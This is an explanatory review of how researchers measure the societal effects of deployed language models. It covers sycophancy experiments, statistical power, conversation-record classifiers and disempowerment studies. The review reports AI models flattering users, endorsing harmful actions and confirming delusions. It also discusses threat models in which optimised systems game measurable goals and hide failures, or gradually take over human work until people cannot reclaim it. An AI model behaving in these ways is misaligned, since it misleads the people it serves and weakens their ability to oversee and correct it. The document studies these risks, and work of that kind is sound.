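# Measuring the societal consequences of deployed language models

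## What counts as a societal consequence of a deployed model

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes text in reply to a user. Companies build these models into chatbots, search engines, office software and programming tools, and as of late 2026 more than a billion people use them. A deployed model is one that the public or organisations use, together with the settings of the product around it. Its societal consequences are the changes in people, groups or institutions that would not have happened without its use.

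The change can be good, bad or neutral. If a patient sees a doctor in time because a chatbot told her to go, her visit is a consequence. So is a gradual change in how people word their emails, which hardly anyone would call good or bad. Much of the literature grew out of safety work and deals mostly with harm. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) defines social impact as a system's effect on people and communities, with a focus on marginalisation and active harm. That focus suits researchers looking for problems to fix, but counting only harms cannot show whether a model has left people better or worse off.

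### One quarrel, four levels

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, withdrew a model update because of it in 2025. Suppose someone has fallen out with a friend and asks a chatbot who was in the right. The model's tendency to agree too readily with users is a model behaviour. Its endorsement of an account that leaves out the friend's side is part of the interaction. The user feels reassured and breaks off the friendship, which is a user outcome. If enough people do the same, fewer quarrels are repaired across the population, which is a population outcome.

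Different kinds of evidence reach different levels.

| Level | Evidence that reaches it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Tests with prepared prompts | Whether real users ask such things |
| Interaction | Conversation records: the stored exchanges, which usually only the developer holds | What the user did after closing the chat |
| User outcome | Randomised experiments; surveys, and panels that question the same people repeatedly; incident reports, for single cases | Whether the effect lasts, and whether it reaches anyone else |
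| Population outcome | Official statistics; traces in public text; natural experiments, in which an outside event exposes some people to a model and not others | Which feature of the model was responsible |

Mathematical models and simulations also bear on the population level, but only on what would happen if their assumptions held.

The example matters because people often ask models for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites one survey in which 30% of teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person for serious conversations, and another in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice. The paper's own study follows the quarrel further along the chain than most studies do.

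The researchers first tested model behaviour by giving 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. In all of these posts, the vote had gone against the writer. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models affirmed what the user had done 47% more than human advisers did. On 6,560 statements describing actions that might harm the writer or someone else, they endorsed the action 47% of the time. These tests, which involve no users, show that the models have a tendency to affirm the writer. They provide little evidence of how often this happens in real quarrels, since people may describe a dispute quite differently to a chatbot in private than to strangers who will vote on it.

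The same researchers ran two experiments to measure user outcomes. In one, 804 people read a fictional dispute and either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply, then answered as if they were the person in the dispute. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model adjusted to be sycophantic or not. Participants in both experiments then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair things, for instance by apologising. In the live chats, the sycophantic model raised people's ratings of how right they had been by about 1.0 point and lowered their willingness to repair things by about 0.5. In the fictional disputes, the effects were about 2.1 and 1.3 points. The effects were therefore half as large or smaller in the more realistic setting, though the live study also steered people towards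 ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, which may explain some of the difference.

The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may help explain the effect. Participants still rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version under the same title in *Science* in March. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, they again found that a single conversation lowers willingness to take responsibility and make repairs.

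All of this evidence concerns what people say they intend to do, and nobody checked whether a friendship ended. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of what happens when models adapt to individual users over time, cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported that they had followed a model's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Self-reported action is better evidence than intention, but weaker than observed action. The study also cites Landes and colleagues, who varied how well a model justified its moral advice and found that people seldom followed badly justified advice. Because users don't simply do what a model advises, showing that a bad reply led to a bad decision requires separate evidence.

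Effects at the population level are even harder to infer from 800 conversations. Inferring them would require knowing how many people bring their quarrels to a chatbot, how often they do so, whom they would otherwise have asked, and whether the friend they quarrelled with is consulting a chatbot too. The later levels are generally hard to observe, partly because the developer has no record of what happens after the chat closes.

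### The terms of measurement

Every claim that a model caused something compares what happened with a **counterfactual**, which is what would have happened without the model. The user in the quarrel might have asked a sister, who might have agreed just as readily, or he might have asked nobody. Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without the chatbot, so they compare groups.

The cleanest way to make the comparison is a **randomised experiment**, which assigns people to conditions by chance, so that the groups differ on average only in the treatment. What the result means depends on what the comparison group gets. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, everyone got advice from a model, and only the sycophancy varied. The results measure how sycophancy affects people who are already taking advice from a model. They do not measure how the existence of chatbots affects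 friendships, which would require a comparison group without a chatbot. The two questions could even have opposite answers, because a mildly sycophantic chatbot might still give better advice than the sister.

An **effect size** is the difference between two groups, usually expressed in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, which measure how widely individuals spread around the average. This unit lets readers compare studies that used different scales. The confidence interval for the live chats implies that willingness to repair dropped by roughly a quarter of an SD, assuming the two groups were equal in size. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who had talked to the sycophantic model would be less willing about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Nobody would notice a difference that small in a single friend, but it might matter a good deal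 over millions of quarrels if it lasted.

A **spillover** is an effect on people who do not use the model themselves. The friend in the example never used a chatbot but still lost a friend. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a model that helps physicians write clinical notes. It affects patients, and may also affect their families, insurers and hospital administrators. Spillovers can also be beneficial. Ziems and colleagues describe an experiment that gave only some tutors an AI assistant to see how their students did.

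Spillovers make comparisons of users with non-users unreliable. Suppose chatbot use led users to end a thousand friendships with non-users. Each group would lose a thousand friendships, so a survey comparing two groups of equal size would find no difference between them, even though chatbot use had harmed both.

A **proxy** is something measured in place of what one wants to know. Willingness to apologise, rated from one to seven, is a proxy for repaired friendships. Energy use is only a rough proxy for environmental damage, because the damage also depends on things like how the local grid generates electricity and where a data centre gets its cooling water.

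**Construct validity** is how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy by counting replies that explicitly affirmed what the user had done. This count misses replies that help the user carry on without passing judgement, which the researchers acknowledge can amount to approval. They also acknowledge that the human judgements they used for comparison, drawn from Reddit votes, popular Reddit answers and newspaper advice columns, probably reflect American norms. Neither limitation invalidates the finding, but the 51% figure is the rate at which models contradicted the verdicts of one online community, not the rate at which they give bad advice.

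### How researchers came to divide the subject

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind report, proposed three layers of evaluation. The capability layer covers the system and its parts, including its outputs, the data used to build it and its energy use. The human interaction layer covers people using the system, and the systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment. The report uses misinformation as an example. Testing a model can show whether it produces false statements, but whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and how the product labels its output. Whether public knowledge suffers depends on factors outside the product, such as fact-checkers and news habits.

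Weidinger and colleagues' human interaction layer includes both the conversation and its effect on the user. It helps to separate the two because conversation records rarely show the effect on the user. Weidinger and colleagues also point out that some population-level effects are too small to detect in individual users and show up only in the aggregate, while others, such as a loss of variety in what people write, do not exist in any single user.

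They then collected the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and sorted them by layer. Most were at the capability layer, and studies of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. Experiments with human participants have multiplied in the three years since.

Solaiman and colleagues made a similar distinction after workshops with thirty experts. They separated what an evaluator can examine in a base system, meaning a model with no particular application yet, from what an evaluator can examine only in society. The first group covers bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, financial costs, environmental impact, and the labour of data labellers and content moderators. The second includes trustworthiness and autonomy, inequality and violence, concentration of authority, labour and creativity, and, again, the environment.

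Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that any evaluation of societal impact rests on a model of how society works, and that such lists rely on a poor one without stating it. In that model, technology is the main cause, the developer is the main actor, and impacts are separate items that somebody can weigh against each other. As a counterexample, they consider a developer whose language model performs badly in an Indigenous language. The obvious remedy is to collect more text in that language, but some Aboriginal and Māori communities would rather keep control of the text and pass it on themselves. Fixing "unequal performance" would then make "data rights" worse, although a list presents them as separate items. Berman and colleagues think the communities should settle this, and they favour overseeing systems in use over predicting their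 effects beforehand. In a footnote, they propose replacing the word "impacts", which brings to mind a collision, with "outcomes".

The objection is strongest against forecasts made before release, which were the main purpose of the lists. It has less force against measuring what has already happened, although it does apply to the four levels if one assumes that causes run in only one direction, because they can also run in reverse. A user who already wants to end a friendship may go to the chatbot for permission. Cheng and colleagues also point out that if people rate sycophantic replies more highly, and developers train on those ratings, the population's preferences help to produce the model behaviour at the start of the chain. The levels show where to look for evidence, but the order of causes has to be established from that evidence.

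### What developers report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of this developers look at. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 post-release sources, 211 of them produced entirely by outsiders. It scores each report on each of Solaiman and colleagues' seven base-system categories, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly).

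Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from how the scores were counted, since a release report scores zero for every topic it omits, while an outside study is included in the collection because it addresses a topic. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, was the best-covered category, but half of the release reports still had nothing on it. The share with nothing was 54% for financial costs, 59% for environmental costs, 65% for unequal performance, 67% for bias, 83% for privacy and 92% for the labour of data workers and moderators. Outsiders could not supply the missing information on labour, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

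Developers have also reported less over time. Reporting of environmental figures declined after the third quarter of 2023. Meta reported in some detail on bias for its earlier models but only vaguely for the latest one in the sample. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and non-profit developers about the reasons, and one said that evaluations tend to happen when they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are a small sample, but the answer is consistent with developers reporting most on offensive output, which quickly embarrasses a company.

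The scores measure how fully a developer reported an evaluation; Reuel and colleagues did not judge the evaluation's quality. They also left effects on people and society out of scope because these depend on how and where people use a model. A developer could therefore get full marks in all seven categories without having learned anything about what people did with its model.

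## Why the main consequences are hard to notice and measure

Some consequences of deployed models are easy to notice. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 lasted a single weekend. Carlini, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, recounts in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025) how the funniest examples of its flattery spread online. Most of the changes that models cause in people and institutions will be harder to notice. The change in any one person is usually small and takes time, a great many people are affected at once, and some of them like the change.

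### Small effects

The smaller an effect is, the more people a study needs to find it. Take the simplest design, which compares the averages of two equal groups, one with the model and one without. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that does not exist, and they want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. That chance is the study's power. With n people per group, chance alone makes the two averages differ by a typical amount, the standard error, of √(2/n) SD. An estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to pass the 5% threshold, and the true effect has to lie another 0.84 above the threshold for the estimate to pass it 80% of the time. The true effect d must therefore equal 2.80 × √(2/n), which gives

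n ≈ 15.7 / d².

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

| True effect (SD) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.02 | about 39,000 |

The live experiment on sycophancy and quarrels, with 800 people, could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.2 standard deviations. That is sensitive enough to test a model that researchers have adjusted to flatter, but probably not to detect a difference between two ordinary products.

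Studies that are too small also mislead when their results are statistically significant. With 200 people per group and a true effect of 0.1 SD, a study reaches significance only about 17% of the time, almost always because chance has raised the estimate to about 0.2 SD or more, at least twice the true effect. A literature of such studies will contain many null results and a few exaggerated ones.

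Small effects matter most at the extremes. Suppose loneliness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and people more than 2 standard deviations (SD) above the average are in serious trouble. They make up 2.28% of the population. If everyone becomes lonelier by 0.05 SD, which no individual would notice, the share rises to 2.56%. In a population of 100 million, that is about 280,000 more people in serious trouble. Because such people are rare, a study that counted them would need about 46,000 participants per group to detect the shift, while a study that compared averages would need 6,280.

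The average doesn't show who changed. If 5% of people become lonelier by 1 SD and nobody else changes, the average still rises by 0.05 SD, but about 680,000 more people cross the threshold. Comparing averages also misses changes that leave the average the same, such as people's texts becoming more alike.

Some severe failures are so rare that an experiment is likely to miss them. Carlini describes a lawsuit in which the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. By Carlini's account, OpenAI acknowledged the problem and said the model was safe in almost all interactions. A model can be safe in almost all interactions and still fail many times, because a fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000 would appear 1,000 times in 100 million conversations. An experiment in which 3,000 people had one conversation each would most likely not include a single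 case.

### Few people are untouched

Measuring a model's effects requires a comparison group that the model has not affected, and such people are becoming scarce. Suppose researchers give one group a chatbot and ask a second group not to use one, but half of the second group does anyway. The measured difference shrinks by half, so the study needs four times as many people. To detect an effect of 0.1 SD, it would need 6,280 people per group instead of 1,570.

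Keeping the second group away from chatbots doesn't remove spillovers. Carlini gives electricity as an example. It is a small part of a data centre's costs (under 10% according to most reports, though he warns that reliable figures are hard to find), so the operator can pay well above the market rate. Nearby households then have to pay more too, even if no one in them has ever used a chatbot.

Spillovers can also make a benefit appear where society gains nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) points to legal services and scientific research, where competition can turn productivity gains into an arms race. If only one side in a lawsuit has a model to draft its arguments, it may win more often. Once both sides have one, neither has an advantage and the judge has more to read. An experiment that gave the model to only some lawyers would still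 show a benefit. Similarly, employers learn less from a good cover letter once every applicant can produce one.

One remedy is to compare whole towns, so that most spillovers stay inside a group. This requires more people, because those in the same town resemble one another and each additional person adds less information. If a study questions 100 people per town, and 2% of the variation in the outcome lies between towns, it needs about three times as many people as a study that assigns individuals. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would then take roughly 4,700 people per group, which means keeping chatbots out of 47 towns, and that is impractical.

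### Outcomes outside the chat

What a user does after reading a model's reply depends on many things that are not in the conversation. In *Assessing Large Language Models*, an essay from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, Saffron Huang writes that judging whether a model makes a biological attack more likely takes more than having experts see what information they can extract from it. One would also have to know how many people would try, how often they would succeed, how much the model adds to an ordinary web search, and whether laboratories would refuse a suspicious order. A complete archive of chats would answer few of these questions, and no archive is complete, since people can run capable models on their own computers.

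Tests that leave out real users can give misleading results. *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026), a review of how researchers assess computer-written text, cites an experiment by Bean and colleagues on health questions. The models did well when researchers gave them the case description directly or when another model played the patient, but much worse with human users, who often explained themselves confusingly. Reiter finds very little research in his field that measures real-world impact, meaning how using a system changes the outcomes its users care about.

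### Slow effects and short-lived models

Suppose regular use of a chatbot weakens some skill by 0.005 SD a month. After four months the effect is 0.02 SD, and a study needs 39,000 people per group to detect it. After twenty months the effect is 0.1 SD, and 1,570 people per group are enough if they all stay in the study. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model more than once. Reiter expects many quantitative results to become outdated quickly for this reason.

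A twenty-month study of chatbot use can show how it affected people over that period, but it cannot easily show which version caused the effects or whether the current version would have the same ones. The withdrawn GPT-4o update was public for a weekend, which is far too short to learn how a year of constant flattery affects someone. Ordinary models expose people to milder sycophancy for much longer, but the degree of sycophancy changes with every version.

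### Harm that users approve of

Complaints are a poor guide to these harms, though they reveal many faults in ordinary products. Users judge a reply by how it reads at the time, but the harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, which they never see. A traveller will complain if a chatbot invents a train, but someone it has talked out of apologising feels understood. Participants in the sycophancy experiments rated the flattering replies as better, and conversation records also show that users tend to approve of chats that risk weakening their judgement.

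A developer that relied on approval ratings could record a shift from frank to flattering advice as an improvement. The GPT-4o update is only a partial counterexample, because its flattery was crude enough for users to recognize and produced absurd replies that they could show one another. Users have little reason to share a slightly flattering reply to a question about a quarrel.

### Changes in processes that nobody understood beforehand

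*Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the consequences will be hard to identify. Organisations are adding models to processes that were already complex, so a change in the results is hard to trace to its cause. Most processes in government, industry and private life are also so poorly understood that a change may go undetected, especially early on.

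Suppose a city's benefits office starts using a language model to draft its decisions, and appeals rise by 10%. The drafts may be worse, but claimants may also have started using chatbots to write their appeals, the rules may have changed that year, or a recession may have brought in harder cases. If the number of appeals had always varied for reasons nobody had studied, a 10% rise might go unnoticed.

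Lai and colleagues drew on a workshop with sixteen participants, including people who track abuses of language models and people experienced in measuring change, and arrived at four questions that any serious measurement has to answer. Which methods reliably detect AI-generated content? What is the baseline? Is the system sprawling, or contained enough for an outsider to observe? What else influences the system? The baseline is the most urgent, because nobody can collect it retroactively.

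### What silence in the data means

When studies and statistics show no effect, either there was none or they could not detect it. How reassuring a null result should be depends on the study's statistical power. Suppose someone thinks an effect of 0.1 SD is as likely as no effect, and a study with 200 people per group then finds nothing. Such a study misses an effect of that size 83% of the time, and it finds nothing 95% of the time when there is no effect, so the probability of an effect should fall only from 50% to about 47%. With 1,570 people per group, the same null result would lower it to about 17%.

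Some researchers think that harm could build up even while the measurements look good. Christiano (2019) notes in *What failure looks like* that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure easily and soon. It can find the best way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects the gap between progress on easily measured goals and progress on goals that are harder to measure to widen. For example, a police force under pressure to reduce complaints can prevent crime, or it can hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. A more powerful search for ways to reduce complaints will find more ways to hide failures and discourage people from complaining.

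Christiano grants that for a while people will notice such problems and repair the measures. He thinks this work will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, and that there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He also argues that fixing small failures may prevent the medium-sized ones that would have alarmed people into acting.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to the economy, culture and the state. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less visibly, because the systems need people to do the work. Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and states depend on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI took over most of this work, institutions would lose a reason to serve the public, even if no AI system tried to seize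 power. The paper cites oil states as a precedent, since their governments are funded by oil revenue and have less need to answer to their citizens.

In the milder version of this scenario, the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve while people's influence shrinks. The paper includes a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. So rising wages would not be evidence against the scenario, at least in its early stages.

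Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect transformative effects to take decades, as with earlier general-purpose technologies, which would give people time to observe and correct problems. A new capability first has to become a product, then people have to learn to use it, and then organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step offers a chance to intervene. In their later guide, they distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which is people using it and changing how they work. Almost a year after "thinking" models (which reason at length before they answer) became available in ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

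They don't claim that anyone can foresee the effects, and they concede that the spread of AI companions and some of the harms of sycophancy surprised most observers. They want much better measurement of the present and institutions that can react quickly.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about speed fits organisations better than private life. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel does not have to wait either. Use can also change suddenly. Their guide reports that the figure for thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to switch such reasoning on automatically. Users who had ignored the feature for a year got it without choosing to.

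Effects that build up slowly are also hard to detect. An effect of 0.1 SD that takes ten years to build up adds 0.01 SD a year, and detecting one year's growth would take 157,000 people per group. Gradual growth is also much harder to separate from other changes than a sudden jump. Small effects on elections are just as hard to detect. A shift of half a percentage point in a close vote could decide the election, but it also amounts to 0.01 SD, so a comparison of voters would again need 157,000 people per group. The guide lists AI manipulation of elections among the widely predicted risks that have not materialised. That is a fair judgement about manipulation so large that observers would almost certainly have noticed it, but the lack of observed manipulation is little evidence against a shift of half a point.

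The argument that good figures can conceal harm has a different weakness. No figures can count against it if bad ones are taken as evidence of harm and good ones as hiding it. Researchers can make the argument testable by predicting that two measures of the same thing will diverge. For example, criminologists already compare police records with surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of a crime. If recorded crime fell while the surveys showed no change, that would give Christiano's worry some support.

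Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence alongside the usual measures of prosperity. Their measures include labour's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of widely consumed content that people create. Labour's share is probably the most useful for now because a century of data provides a baseline, although it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The complexity of legislation, which they also propose measuring, has this problem to a greater degree. They leave open how to distinguish people whom AI helps from people it is displacing. They offer no data showing that people have lost influence so far, but describe mechanisms by which this could happen, mostly involving systems that can broadly replace human work.

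Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and none from people who see what is happening and resist. People may even resist before advanced AI arrives, because the expectation of it could set off conflict, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which society stays passive. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Jedlička's supporting cases are historical analogies, which he calls mainly heuristic, so they cannot show whether resistance would succeed.

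Expectations are also an unreliable substitute for measurement. People prepared for AI to manipulate elections but were surprised by AI companions. Narayanan and Kapoor's account works well for sudden, obvious faults like those in the GPT-4o update, which users noticed and the developer reversed within days. It gives much less reason for confidence about slow changes that most people experience and many enjoy.

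### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update quickly partly because almost nobody had come to depend on it in a weekend. If ten years of evidence showed that pupils who learn to write with models reason less well as adults, schools would already have rebuilt their courses around models, and many teachers would never have taught without them. Christiano described an extreme case of such dependence on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). He argued that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers,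 they have no other way of getting it done, and the system they created is powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back.

Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can reverse later, since better forecasts would not remove the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly call for institutions that react quickly. Both approaches depend on somebody noticing the consequences in time, and the dilemma applies to measurement as well. A baseline is easy to collect before a technology spreads, but at that point nobody knows what to record. A baseline for writing exists largely by luck, because publishers, journals and online forums had archived decades of text before chatbots arrived, but nobody kept a comparable record of how people settled their quarrels.

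## What conversation records show and where they mislead

Conversation records are the most direct evidence of what people ask deployed models and what they get in reply. Developers can't simply publish these records, because they are full of details about illnesses, trade secrets and other people's names, and there are far too many for anyone to read. Developers usually sort the conversations with a language model and publish only the totals.

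### Counting conversations that nobody reads

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, does this with a system called Anthropic Insights, known as Clio until August 2026. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

1. Researchers draw a sample of conversations and write a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on or whether the assistant pushes back at any point.
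2. Claude answers each question for each conversation, under instructions to leave out private details. An ordinary program supplies simple facts such as the number of messages.
3. The system tallies the answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions. It converts free-text answers into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, and then sorts neighbouring answers into groups, or clusters.
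4. The system drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. Claude looks at examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description. A further check removes any description that contains private information.
6. Researchers see the descriptions and the totals, but never the conversations.

Running the system on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. To test it, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. The system put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can distinguish a request for code from a request for a recipe, but little evidence that it can tell whether a reply was sycophantic or a user was upset, because the test did not cover those judgments.

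*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler procedure on OpenAI's records. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards, took one message from each and removed personal details automatically. A language model then classified each message, with up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers had fixed the categories in advance, such as whether the message was related to paid work and which of 24 topics it belonged to.

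Fixed categories are easier to check and compare over time than open-ended clusters, but unanticipated uses end up under "other". Clusters can reveal such uses. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts through clustering that were producing spam for search engines. Each conversation had looked unremarkable on its own.

Three OpenAI annotators also labelled 149 messages by hand, so that Chatterji and colleagues could compare their labels with the classifier's. The messages came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a third-party chatbot whose users had agreed to share them. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement, is 0 if two sets of labels agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they agree completely.

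| What the label records | Classifier and most common human label | Two humans, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the message is for paid work | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Whether the user is asking, doing or expressing | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Topic, in broad groups | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Whether the user seems satisfied | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The classifier's lead in the first three rows is partly an artefact, because taking the most common of three labels removes some individual errors. The last row matters more for societal consequences, because neither people nor the model could reliably tell from the text whether a user was satisfied, and satisfaction is much simpler to judge than whether a conversation did someone good.

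### What people use chatbots for

Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Practical guidance, information and writing made up about 77% of conversations. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%.

Those last figures contradict an estimate by Zao-Sanders, who concluded from Reddit, Quora and online articles that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues think his sources were unrepresentative, which seems right, because people post about falling in love with a chatbot far more often than about using one to shorten a paragraph. Conversation records are most useful for correcting this sort of impression.

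The 1.9% is probably too low, though. The classifier assigned messages to the topic group that includes relationships less often than human annotators did. It also gave each message only one label, and its instructions list an apology email to one's boss under personal writing, so a request to word a message to an estranged friend would probably not count as discussing a relationship. Even if 1.9% is correct, it amounts to about 50 million of the 2.6 billion messages that users sent each day in June 2025.

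Results from one product also don't carry over to another. Programming made up 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages and, in an Anthropic study, 33% of work-related Claude conversations. Part of the gap comes from comparing all messages with work conversations only. But even among work messages on ChatGPT, technical help of every kind made up just over 10%, so most of the gap seems to come from who uses each product and for what.

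OpenAI now publishes such figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026 and breaks messages down by topic, region, age group and whether they concern work. It leaves out company accounts and the programming tool Codex, so OpenAI says it probably understates business and technical use. OpenAI adds enough random noise to the totals to guarantee mathematically that they reveal almost nothing about any single message. Anyone may reuse the data under the licence in *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders can recombine the published totals, but they can't run new analyses on the underlying messages.

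### Conversations that could disempower people

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked beyond topics for conversations that might leave people less in charge of their own lives. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, a resident is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is just scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't really believe that, or, if she is short of time, draft a public comment for her that misstates her position. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered for that reason.

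A transcript rarely reveals what somebody truly values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment *potential*, in three forms:

- **Reality distortion potential.** In mild cases the model lets a small error pass. In severe ones it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.
- **Value judgement distortion potential.** The user hands moral judgements to the model, in severe cases systematically.
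- **Action distortion potential.** The user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values, in severe cases many of them and in several parts of life.

The researchers also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: the user treats the model as an authority, is emotionally attached to it, depends on it, or is vulnerable, for example because of a personal crisis. The levels on all seven scales are none, mild, moderate and severe.

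The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out those with no apparent relevance, and a larger one rated the remaining 110,000 or so. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The other two forms were rarer, though each exceeded 0.01%. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

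Personal topics carried most of the risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up some 40% of use.

When the model distorted reality, it usually did so by agreeing with the user and rarely by inventing things. The distortions were most often about what another person thought or felt. In some conversations, the model agreed that colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting the user. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Users usually asked for these judgments and scripts, and few objected to what they got. The sycophancy experiments had shown that such agreement can change what people intend to do about a quarrel, and the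 conversation records show that people seek it without being prompted.

#### Potential and harm

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that potential disempowerment had become actual, such as a user who reported acting on a false belief or regretting a message the model had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had sent a drafted message to a partner or relative and immediately regretted it. They found no actual distortion of value judgements. They regard these rates as probable lower bounds, since people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot, and people with a false belief don't know it is false.

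A finding of potential disempowerment is much weaker than a finding of harm. The researchers compare it to the position of a doctor, who could disempower a patient by controlling the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, though a good doctor helps. In one example of a severe case from the classifier's instructions, a user believes that her husband is a narcissist who is poisoning her, and the model, without checking the claim, urges her to leave immediately. The model has fed a delusion if she is wrong and may have saved her life if she is right, but the transcript would look much the same in both cases. A rating also doesn't measure what would have happened otherwise.

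#### How well the classifier works

To check the models' ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The larger model's rating matched the person's exactly in 74% of cases and was within one step in 96%.

The second number is a lenient measure because it counts near matches. On a four-step scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one step of every rating except "severe". A moderate case that the model rates severe also counts as a near match, although the published severe rates depend on telling the two apart. For the signs of actual disempowerment, the researchers adjusted their instructions until the output matched their own judgement on a handful of examples.

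#### The rise over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

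The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, and a change of model alone should have produced a jump. Users also brought more personal matters to Claude, but the rate rose within the high-risk topics too, so a shift in topics can't be the whole explanation. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have been leaving ratings.

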